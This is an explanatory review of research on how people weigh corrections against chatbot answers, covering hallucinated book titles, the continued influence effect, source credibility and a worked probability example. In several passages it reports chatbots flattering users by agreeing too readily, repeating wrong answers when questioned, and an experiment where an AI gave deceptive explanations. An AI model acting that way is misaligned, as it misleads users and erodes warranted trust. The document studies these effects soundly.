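# How users respond to corrections that conflict with an AI system's answers

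## What happens when a correction contradicts a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation. The ones in wide use today run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. They are usually right, but when they are wrong, the user often can't tell from the answer itself. Sometimes the user then gets a correction from a librarian, a doctor, a fact-checker, a web page or a second chatbot. Researchers in psychology, communication and computer science study which source people believe when this happens, why, and how the conflict affects their trust in each. In experiments, people mostly believe the corrections they receive, but librarians and others who deal with the public describe people who refuse to.

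A reader might ask a chatbot what else a favourite novelist has written and get a title the novelist never wrote. When the reader asks for it at the library, the librarian searches the catalogue, finds nothing, and explains that the book does not exist. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that patrons have brought him requests like this since late 2022. Researchers call the invented title a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact.

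The episode has four steps: an answer, a belief, a correction and a response. One step doesn't always lead to the next. A reader may doubt the title from the start, so that the librarian only confirms a suspicion, or may believe it and never ask anyone. "Correction" here means any message that a claim someone has received is false. A fact-check is a correction that somebody publishes after research. A self-correction comes from the chatbot that made the error, and an external correction comes from anyone or anything else.

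After hearing the librarian, the reader can do at least six things:

- accept the correction and ask for a book that exists;
- reject it and go on believing in the title, like the people in Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* who insist that invented books are real;
- split the difference, for instance by deciding that the book exists but went out of print (where the claim is a number, people can simply settle between the two figures);
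- ask the chatbot again;
- consult a third source, such as the publisher;
- give up judging, which researchers call judgment suspension when a person who lacks the knowledge declines to answer or says "I don't know".

Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a poor check, because the same system produces both answers. In February 2026 a user asked ScottAI, the AI reference agent of Carnegie Mellon University's libraries, whether the libraries offered an audiobook streaming service. According to CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), the agent wrongly answered yes, relying on a 2019 news article, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing articles about those claims, and got misinformation both times. A chatbot can also accept a correction too easily. Gubailovsky,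 in *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reported that Stanford researchers had found a growing tendency in language models to agree with the user. If a model has this tendency and changes its answer when a user passes on a librarian's correction, the change is weak evidence that the librarian was right.

Some claims are also easier for the reader to check than others. Published novels appear in catalogues and bookshops, so a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the book doesn't exist. The same search is weaker evidence against an unpublished letter in an archive, which may not be listed anywhere. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

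### Four outcomes that can move apart

Studies measure belief in the claim, trust in the chatbot, trust in the corrector, and later behaviour. Any of these can change without the others changing. A user might accept that a novel the chatbot mentioned does not exist and still trust the chatbot on everything else, or might trust it less but still consult it first next time because it is quick. Researchers usually measure trust by asking about perceived credibility, which has two parts, expertise (whether the source is knowledgeable) and trustworthiness (whether the source is honest).

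Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, caught belief and trust coming apart. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which at some point made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later each person got a correction from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.79 points after Drew's self-correction, 3.00 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 2.61 after the web page's, with no significant difference between them. Trust in Drew did differ. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew had corrected itself, against 4.79 when Dr. Kerry had done it and 4.76 when the web page had. Those who met Dr. Kerry rated the newcomer at 5.29, above Drew. A researcher who had measured only belief would have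 called the three corrections equivalent. (Sen and Lee measured trustworthiness once, at the end, so these numbers compare groups and don't track any one person's trust as it falls.)

People can change their minds even when they have relatively little trust in the source of a correction. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Among 2,594 people, the effect was larger for those who initially trusted AI more, by about 2 belief points for each step on the trust scale. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points relative to a control group that had discussed something unrelated.

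Later behaviour matters most in practice, and a drop in belief doesn't guarantee that it will change. The main finding of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is that the dialogues build no lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones, so a person can drop one false belief and be no better prepared for the next. Psychologists have also long studied the continued influence effect, in which false information goes on shaping people's reasoning after a correction.

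### Rejecting a correction and never looking for one

Someone who still believes in the invented novel a month later may have argued with a librarian and remained convinced they were right, or they may never have gone to the library. The two cases look alike from the outside but need different remedies, because a more convincing correction can help only someone who hears it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how feedback affects a chatbot's persuasiveness. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The experimenters had instructed it to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong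 chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the always-right one. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The 48% doesn't show resistance to correction, because those participants received none. The 21% is probably close to a best case, because the feedback came from the experimenters, who presumably knew the answers, and a librarian or a stranger online starts with less authority.

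Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is right, so applying either term requires knowing whether the answer was correct. Overreliance includes both users who reject a valid correction and users who never look for one. Underreliance includes users who accept a mistaken correction when the chatbot was right.

### How often chatbots are wrong

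That last case is common enough to matter because current chatbots are right about most things. Their error rate depends heavily on the questions asked and on what the evaluator counts as an error.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions of a kind most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants, and a model passed a family only if it answered every variant correctly on all four tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try and the rest from questions it sometimes got right, which is why asking again can produce either the same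 mistake or a different answer.

These figures don't measure how often chatbots err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, and they didn't let the models search the web. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many users never upload an image. The finding that wrong answers mostly came without a warning does apply to users' situation, however. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

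Questions about voting are harder, because the rules vary by place and change. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) wrote that Anthropic objected because part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the test replied that it had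 found similar results on the web version.

Other studies reported different failure rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that in May the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Gardner's own figure for clear factual errors was 5.1% across all election questions, including those about candidates and their policies. Much of this variation probably comes from the scoring, since an answer that omits an exception fails a test for completeness but may pass a test for false statements. The tests also covered different services and months.

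Some results are more favorable to chatbots. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. On the 22 questions they scored by hand, many answers were accurate and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics, though some gave old rules as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time when reporters asked about them. Caulfield, an expert the reporters consulted, said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". Invented books may also be disappearing, at least for people with the latest models, since the Stanford researchers in Gubailovsky's article found that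 the newest models almost never make up references.

People who correct chatbots also make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family with pen and paper and no outside help. On the questions that made it into the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. That is below the best models' single-try score, even though the researchers had selected the questions partly because people could answer them. On the larger set of draft questions, people did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and best on images (84%). The models showed the reverse order on the final questions, scoring 98% on the mathematical ones and 83% on images. So it is fairly reasonable for a user to believe a friend over a chatbot about what is in a photograph, and the chatbot over the friend about a logic puzzle.

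Whether it makes sense to dismiss a correction depends on how often the chatbot and the critic are each wrong when they disagree. A critic who has checked is wrong less often than one going from memory, so the librarian, who has just searched the catalogue, is in a stronger position than the friend. Dismissing a correction is an error only if the correction was true or the user had good reason to think it was.

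### Kinds of evidence

Experimenters know which claim is false because they choose it. In some experiments, they show people AI answers and vary the wording, source label or apparent confidence, which can show what makes a wrong answer believable. In others, they give people a task and an unreliable AI helper, then record who follows its advice and who checks it. Usually nobody in these studies contradicts the AI, so the results are evidence about the belief a correction has to overcome and whether people look for a correction.

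Fewer experiments also show participants a correction. Because participants are randomly assigned to different versions, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the correction or its source. But the setting is artificial, since the correction always arrives, usually within minutes, and concerns a topic in which few people have much at stake, such as the iron content of spinach. Experiments with a second adviser, human or machine, are closer to a real dispute because participants have to choose between two sources, neither of which is marked as correct. Theories of persuasion and memory help explain the results and predict where they won't hold, but researchers can't use them to determine how often users accept a correction.

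In reports from libraries, courts and private conversations, unlike in the experiments, people chose their own questions, often cared about the answers, and could walk away. On the social network X, many disputes over the answers of its chatbot, Grok, take place in public. None of this evidence shows how often people refuse corrections, because nobody counts those who accept them quietly. For example, a librarian has nothing to tell a reporter when a patron accepts that a book doesn't exist and borrows a different one.

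## Theories of why people discount corrections

Psychologists began studying corrections decades before AI chatbots were in common use, mostly with news reports, rumours and courtroom evidence. Their theories explain in different ways why people discount corrections. Some concern memory and propose that a person accepts a correction but goes on reasoning as if they had never received it. Others concern how people judge the source of the original claim and the source of the correction, or what they assume about machines. A user may also be right to discount a correction if they have little reason to trust the person making it.

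### The continued influence effect

Much of the research on memory builds on an experiment that used a story about a warehouse fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), 61 University of Michigan students read a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire investigation. A short circuit in a closet seems to have started the fire. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all consistent with those contents. For some students, the eleventh message was a correction from the same investigator, who reported that the closet had been empty.

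After a recall test and a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, or on someone's carelessness in storing them. Those who had read no correction gave an average of 3.88, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction. This is an example of the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim they know is false.

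Reading about paint and gas was not enough to produce the effect. Another group read that a shop across the street sold both. Most of them remembered this too, but they averaged only 1.13 such answers. The claim about the closet persisted because it explained the fire.

If so, a correction should work better when it offers another explanation. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 more students. Along with the correction, some of them read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags. The figures are averages per student.

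| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone barely reduced the students' reliance on the paint and gas. Students who were also given arson as a replacement explanation relied on the paint and gas much less, even though fewer of them remembered the correction (75%, against 95% of those who got the correction alone). But they still mentioned the paint or gas directly about as often as the other students who had read about them, so the replacement didn't remove the false claim from their accounts.

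Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that students who got a correction immediately made as many inferences from the false claim as those who got it later in the story. The false claim's influence therefore wasn't due to the correction coming too late, after readers had drawn conclusions that they would then have to find and undo.

Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) reviewed psychologists' explanations in *Misinformation and Its Correction*. In the explanation that best fits the arson result, people build a mental model of an event as a chain of causes leading to an outcome. A retraction removes a link, and people may prefer a wrong account to an incomplete one. Other explanations involve retrieval. People may store a correction as a "not true" tag on the original memory and later recall the memory without the tag, or they may remember the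 claim but forget which report it came from. Psychologists have not settled on one explanation, and more than one could be right.

According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, a replacement has to be plausible and explain what the false claim explained, and ideally it also explains why anyone made the claim. Their example is Iraq's supposed weapons sites. Learning that a suspected site was really a grain silo doesn't explain the original suspicion, but learning that it was a chemical factory could, because a factory might contain some of the same components as a weapons site. For an invented novel, the librarian could similarly explain that chatbots sometimes make up plausible titles, and then name the books the author did write.

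On this theory, a user who accepts a correction to a chatbot's claim should still rely on the claim wherever it explained something. A wrong explanation of someone's symptoms should be hard to dislodge, especially if the doctor who rejects it has no diagnosis to offer yet. An invented book title explains very little, so a plain denial should be enough. The continued influence effect is therefore a poor explanation for the stories librarians tell. Their difficult patrons are arguing about titles, which should be the easiest kind of claim to give up. They also reject the correction openly, while the Michigan students mostly remembered it and never disputed it.

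### How much of a false claim survives

The bare correction in the warehouse experiments was unusually weak. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that a retraction can cut people's references to the false information by up to half. Johnson and Seifert cautioned that their results might reflect quirks of one text, although other researchers had found similar effects with other materials.

Pooled results look better for corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't entirely remove the effect of a false claim, but what remained on average was tiny, a correlation of −.05 that only just reached statistical significance. More survived when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times before the correction,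 or when the correction arrived after a delay. (The finding about delay doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1994 result, since a few messages in a booklet are a very short delay.)

The literature can look contradictory partly because researchers make two different comparisons. Some compare corrected people with people who heard only the false claim, which shows how much the correction achieved. Others compare corrected people with people who never heard the claim, which shows how much of it persists. A correction can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. In a 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science, Chan and Albarracín gave the two effects opposite signs and averaged them. The result, 0.19 standard deviations, was not distinguishable from zero, meaning that about as much misinformation persisted as the corrections had removed. Several later papers cited this result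 as evidence that corrections of scientific misinformation fail. Butler and colleagues objected that it came from pooling two different effects. In their 2025 reply, Chan and Albarracín defended the method but agreed that corrections have an effect, which was 0.39 standard deviations when measured against people who heard only the false claim.

Their reply also gives a reason to distrust both sets of studies a little. The distribution of published results suggested that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failures, and those who study persistence tend not to publish cases in which little persisted. If so, each group somewhat exaggerates the effect it studies.

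*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) may offer the most useful comparison for understanding the gap between experiments and the field. Corrections had a correlation of .48 with belief when the experimenters had made up the false claim, but only .14 when it was a real claim already in circulation. Chatbots produce both kinds of claim. A hallucinated title is new to the person who reads it, so correcting it should work about as well as correcting the made-up claims. But a user may have heard many times that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron before a chatbot repeated it.

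Outside the laboratory, corrections may also fail to reach people. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe how the makers of Listerine, after more than 50 years of falsely advertising the mouthwash as a remedy for colds and sore throats, had to spend $10 million on television spots retracting the claim. The 16-month campaign reduced belief in the claim, but 42% of Listerine users still thought the company promoted the mouthwash as a cold remedy. People can easily miss a five-second disclosure in the middle of an advertisement or a fact-check they would have to look for. Belief also tends to drift back in the weeks after a correction, which a half-hour experiment can't detect.

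### What became of the backfire effect

Around 2010, many researchers feared that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to correct. Lewandowsky and colleagues took this possibility seriously in their review, citing an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler in which Republicans became more committed to claims such as that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. They also described a test of a leaflet that listed myths and facts about flu vaccination. Half an hour after reading it, people mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen it, supposedly because the leaflet had made the myths familiar.

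Neither finding has held up well. Later researchers could not reproduce the leaflet result, and repeating a false claim while correcting it now looks harmless or even helpful. On the political version, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarizes large replications, covering thousands of participants and dozens of polarized issues, in which corrections generally moved people towards the facts. Worldview still affects how far people move, but a smaller move towards the facts is not a backfire effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they suited the audience's outlook.

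Wise and colleagues reported something like a backfire in an experiment in which 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot. Every version of the chatbot gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour cuts and another to favour increases. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, reinforcing their original position. The study was exploratory, covered one issue and lost about a third of the people it had recruited. It also tested arguments about what a government should do rather than corrections of fact. If the result replicates, it would suggest that corrections could backfire when they touch people's values, though a question such as whether a novel exists rarely does.

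A correction backfires only if the person believes the original claim more strongly afterward than before. Arguing with the correction isn't enough to show this. When a patron argues with a librarian who has corrected a claim in a book, the librarian can't tell whether the patron's belief in the book has grown stronger or the patron is just stating the same belief more loudly.

### Source credibility

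People judge a claim partly by who makes it, especially when they lack the motivation, opportunity or knowledge to examine the claim itself. Someone who has turned to a chatbot for an answer usually lacks the knowledge. The theory therefore predicts that when a correction conflicts with the chatbot's answer, the user will side with the source that seems more expert and more honest.

The evidence partly supports the idea that people discount corrections from sources they don't trust. However, the credibility of the false claim's source seems to matter more than the corrector's. A corrector's perceived honesty may also matter more than their expertise, although expertise seems to matter more on health and science. That would help explain why a librarian's professional skill doesn't persuade a patron who accuses them of hiding secret books.

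People are also careless about sources. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages denying climate change were about equally persuasive whether readers thought the oil company Exxon or ordinary donors had funded the research. People also often remember the gist of a message after forgetting where it came from. Months later, someone might remember that a novelist wrote a certain book but forget that the claim came from a chatbot they no longer trust.

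When a new source labels a claim false, people tend to think less of whoever made it, and the further their opinion of that source falls, the less they believe the claim. Part of a correction's effect therefore seems to come from the damage to the original source's reputation. This is awkward for a company that runs a chatbot, and Sen and Lee call the general problem a "corrections dilemma". Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the false claim, which gives a chatbot's owner some reason to prefer self-correction.

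A correction can also make the person who gives it seem less credible. People rate a source as more credible when they already believe what it tells them, and Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that this can become circular. A library patron who is sure that a book exists can take a librarian's denial as proof that the librarian is incompetent, and then discount whatever else the librarian says. Tone may make this worse, because people dislike being told what to think. Mock jurors told to ignore a piece of evidence convicted more often when the judge explained the ruling at length than when the judge gave no explanation.

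### Machines as sources

The research above would apply even if the source were not a machine. The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar proposed that when it is one, people use a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic, assuming that the machine's answer must be objective and accurate. The heuristic also has a negative form, the belief that machines lack human intuition. Seeing a machine at work is supposed to trigger either belief, even in people who would not hold it on reflection.

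The heuristic predicts that a user will side with the chatbot against a human critic on a factual question, since the user may suspect the human of having an opinion or an agenda. It predicts that the user will side with the human on whether a poem is moving or a friend is angry. The theory is of little use when the critic is a second chatbot, because the heuristic would favour both equally. Experimenters have also had to test the heuristic on chatbots directly, because a program that chats like a person may not trigger it as strongly as a calculator does.

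Researchers who study automated aids have described a related belief, that automation performs almost perfectly. People who hold it may forgive a colleague's mistake because everyone makes them, but see a machine that makes one as broken. This leads to the opposite prediction, that users who see an AI system corrected will lose trust in it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model and a person to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when it had beaten the human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If chatbot users behave the same way, one good correction should lead them to take all their questions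 to a person, such as a librarian, instead.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different times. The machine heuristic describes what people assume before they know of any error, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw the true outcomes and could tell for themselves that the model was wrong. When a critic contradicts a chatbot, the user often has only the critic's word that the chatbot made an error.

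### A worked example

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a correction should change someone's belief. Suppose a chatbot calls a claim true, a critic calls it false, and the user initially considered both equally likely. A reliable source is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. The user thinks the chatbot is 80% likely to be reliable and the critic 50% likely, and assumes that their errors are independent.

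1. The chance that the chatbot is right is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This is how strongly the user believes the claim before the critic speaks.
2. The chance that the critic is right is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.
3. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance of a right chatbot and a wrong critic is 0.86 × 0.275 = 0.2365. The chance of a wrong chatbot and a right critic is 0.14 × 0.725 = 0.1015.
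4. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.2365 / (0.2365 + 0.1015), or about 70%.

The disagreement is also evidence about the sources' reliability. Two sources that are each right 95% of the time disagree only when exactly one is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. If either source guesses at random between two answers, they disagree half the time.

| Who is reliable | Chance beforehand | Chance of disagreeing | Product | Chance after they disagree |
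|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 11% |
| Only the chatbot | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 59% |
| Only the critic | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 15% |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 15% |

Adding the rows in which each source is reliable gives the user's updated trust in that source, which falls from 80% to about 70% for the chatbot and from 50% to about 26% for the critic. The critic, who may well have been right, has lowered the user's belief in the claim by 16 percentage points (from 86% to 70%) and lost about half of the user's trust. The user has reasoned correctly from the starting assumptions, though the critic would see the result as stubbornness.

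Those assumptions decide the outcome. With initial trust in the chatbot still at 80%, varying the critic's gives:

| Initial trust in the critic | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the chatbot afterwards | Trust in the critic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 77% | 8% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 26% |
| 80% | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 95% | 32% | 48% | 87% |
| 100% | 24% | 43% | 100% |

If a user initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, they always end up favouring whichever source they trusted more at the start. With initial trust in the chatbot at 80%, they side with a single critic only if their initial trust in that critic is above 80%. If two independent critics, each trusted at 50%, call the claim false, the user's belief in it drops to 47%, slightly in the critics' favour.

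Prior belief also matters. If the user thought the claim 80% likely before asking anyone, perhaps because it is a familiar myth, the original disagreement leaves their belief in the claim at 90% and their trust in the critic at 15%. The circle that Lewandowsky and colleagues described appears here without any bias. Whether a real user is biased depends on whether the starting figures were reasonable.

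The same arithmetic shows how the machine heuristic and algorithm aversion could both be right. Users who expect more of a chatbot would resist a bare contradiction more, but would also lose more trust in the chatbot once they knew it was wrong. If a user expects a reliable chatbot to be right 95% of the time, belief in the claim is 70% after the critic's bare contradiction, and trust in the chatbot falls to 29% if the user then learns for certain that it was wrong. If the user expects 99%, the figures are 76% and 7%. If the user expects 85%, roughly what one might allow a knowledgeable friend, they are 57% and 55%.

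The model has several flaws, and the most important is probably its assumption that sources are independent. A second chatbot may have learned from much the same text as the first, and a web page may have copied its facts from a chatbot. The worst case is asking the same chatbot again. If the user in the original example counts the repeated answer as a new source of the same quality, their belief rises from 70% to 93%, although they have no new information. People seem prone to this mistake. In an experiment that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, people who read one person's statement several times estimated that more people shared the view.

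Another problem is that the user's 80% estimate may be wrong. Users seldom have a record of a chatbot's past answers, so they judge an answer by how it reads, and chatbots write smoothly whether or not they are right. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reviews evidence that people mistake ease of reading for truth. Repetition makes statements easier to process and therefore more believable, even to people who know the facts, and a photograph that proves nothing makes a trivia claim seem truer. If a user gave the chatbot 80% because it sounded confident, when only 50% was justified, the original example should have ended at even odds. The user could reason correctly from the mistaken 80% and still be too confident that the critic is wrong.

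Finally, many of the Michigan students could report that the closet had been empty and, a few questions later, attribute the explosions to gas cylinders inside it. The model doesn't explain this, because it represents belief as a single number that the user applies to every later judgement.

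## Experiments on what makes a wrong AI answer credible

The more firmly a user believes a chatbot's answer, the more a correction has to overcome. Experimenters have varied features such as how an answer reads, whether it gives reasons and who supposedly wrote it, and asked people how much they believed it. When the wording is identical, people tend to trust an answer more if it is attributed to a human expert than to a chatbot, so a chatbot's advantage seems to lie mostly in how it writes.

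### Conversation and fluency

Sundar, who proposed the machine heuristic, has tested it on chatbots that give false answers. For *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar recruited 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared list and got a reply containing misinformation, written in a more or less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one reply claimed ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was as absurd as the ginger claim.

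Liao and Sundar explain the effect through the negative form of the heuristic, the belief that machines lack intuition. A conversational reply weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. In their account, the chatbot gained credibility by seeming less like a machine. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers controlled the assistant's style but could only measure what participants thought about machines.

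Another experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, showed 1,059 people in Germany information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants saw a chat that unfolded message by message, with typing indicators, and others saw the same content all at once under headings. Participants rated the source of the unfolding chat as more objective and more trustworthy, although the researchers had expected the chat to seem more human and therefore less objective. The effect was about the same whether the supposed author was a chatbot or a human scientist. Beliefs about machines can't explain why a chat format would make a scientist seem more trustworthy. Perhaps people associate quick replies with honesty, or perhaps conversation is just a familiar way of being told things. The sunscreen experiment differed from the earlier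 one, though, in that it changed only the timing and layout of the text.

Fluent writing can also make up for errors in users' ratings. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them but given the system credit for its style. In either case, a user who relies on that overall impression to decide whether to believe the next answer will be misled.

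Tone seems to matter as well. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), warmth increased agreement with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Confidence has a less consistent effect. In an experiment with 24 participants at Aalborg University, participants rated confidently worded answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source, but some trusted it less. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one said, and others thought a chatbot that admitted uncertainty was more honest. The experiment shows that both reactions exist, but the sample is too small to tell us much about how common each one is.

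### Warnings and checks

Chatbot companies commonly warn users that answers may be wrong, as OpenAI does with its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Greussing and colleagues tested a stronger notice in an earlier experiment, conducted in October 2023 with 508 people in Germany. All of them read a chat about sunscreen between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI. One group also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

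The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but this effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. Participants' existing attitude to chatbots had a much larger effect. For trustworthiness, its effect size (Cohen's *f*) was 0.55, compared with 0.07 for the notice.

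Many participants may have ignored the notice, since 55% failed a question that checked whether they had taken it in, but excluding them from the analysis didn't produce an effect. The notice may also have been too generic. It tells nothing new to someone who already knows that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, and unlike a correction, which singles out a claim, it gives them no reason to doubt a particular answer.

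The notice could also do little good, because everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct. Liao and Sundar tested a warning alongside false claims, and it was no more effective. One of their four groups saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and another saw no warning. Before continuing, a third group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply. The fourth group could choose whether to click such a button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

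It is reasonable to conclude that clicking made people more sceptical if they had to click, because the researchers assigned people to that group at random. The conclusion is less secure for those who had a choice, since people who already doubted the assistant were probably more likely to check. Suppose that doubters rate their trust in the assistant at 3 out of 7, believers rate theirs at 5, and checking changes nobody's mind. If only the doubters click, the clickers will average 3 and everyone else 5, and clicking will appear to have lowered trust by two points.

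McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when checking was optional. The rest did not, although they had a button for it and some of the claims were ridiculous. It's hard to say whether the proportion who check would be higher or lower in ordinary use. The participants had little reason to check, because they hadn't chosen their own questions and had no illness to worry about. But people also tend to be more diligent when they know researchers are watching.

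### Reasons for believing a false claim

Chatbots usually give reasons for their claims, and the reasons can be as false as the claims. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true or fake, then received accurate or deceptive feedback from an AI. Some participants got only a verdict of true or false, while others also got an explanation.

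Deceptive feedback with an explanation moved people further towards believing misinformation than a deceptive verdict alone. Deceptive explanations could also be more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because people judge most headlines correctly to begin with, so an honest AI mostly agrees with them and leaves their beliefs unchanged, while a deceptive one mostly contradicts them and has more chances to change their minds. The same could be true of the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, in which the always-wrong chatbot was the more persuasive one when participants got no feedback. If so, neither result means that lies are inherently more convincing than the truth.

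Explanations that had no logical connection to the headline were less persuasive, so participants were evaluating the reasoning to some extent. But a logically valid argument can rest on a false premise, which a reader who doesn't know the subject can't detect by reasoning alone. Knowing the subject should help, but confidence in one's own knowledge may not, since some participants who had it were influenced more by the misleading explanations. The participants were mainly US citizens fluent in English, and the experiment took place online, with headlines they had not sought out.

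Explanations may also make a false claim harder to correct, as in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiments. If a chatbot gives reasons to believe a false headline, a correction that only says the headline is false leaves those reasons unanswered. A fact-checker would probably do better to address the reasons as well as the conclusion.

### Human and machine labels

The experiments so far mostly changed the content or presentation of the AI's answer. Others keep the words the same and change only the supposed author, which tests more directly whether people defer to machines.

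For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg ran an experiment with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs. The researchers attributed the advice to a registered nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. For the first two questions, they also varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect. The unexpected advice was still accurate, such as a version that endorsed full-fat dairy along with fewer carbohydrates.

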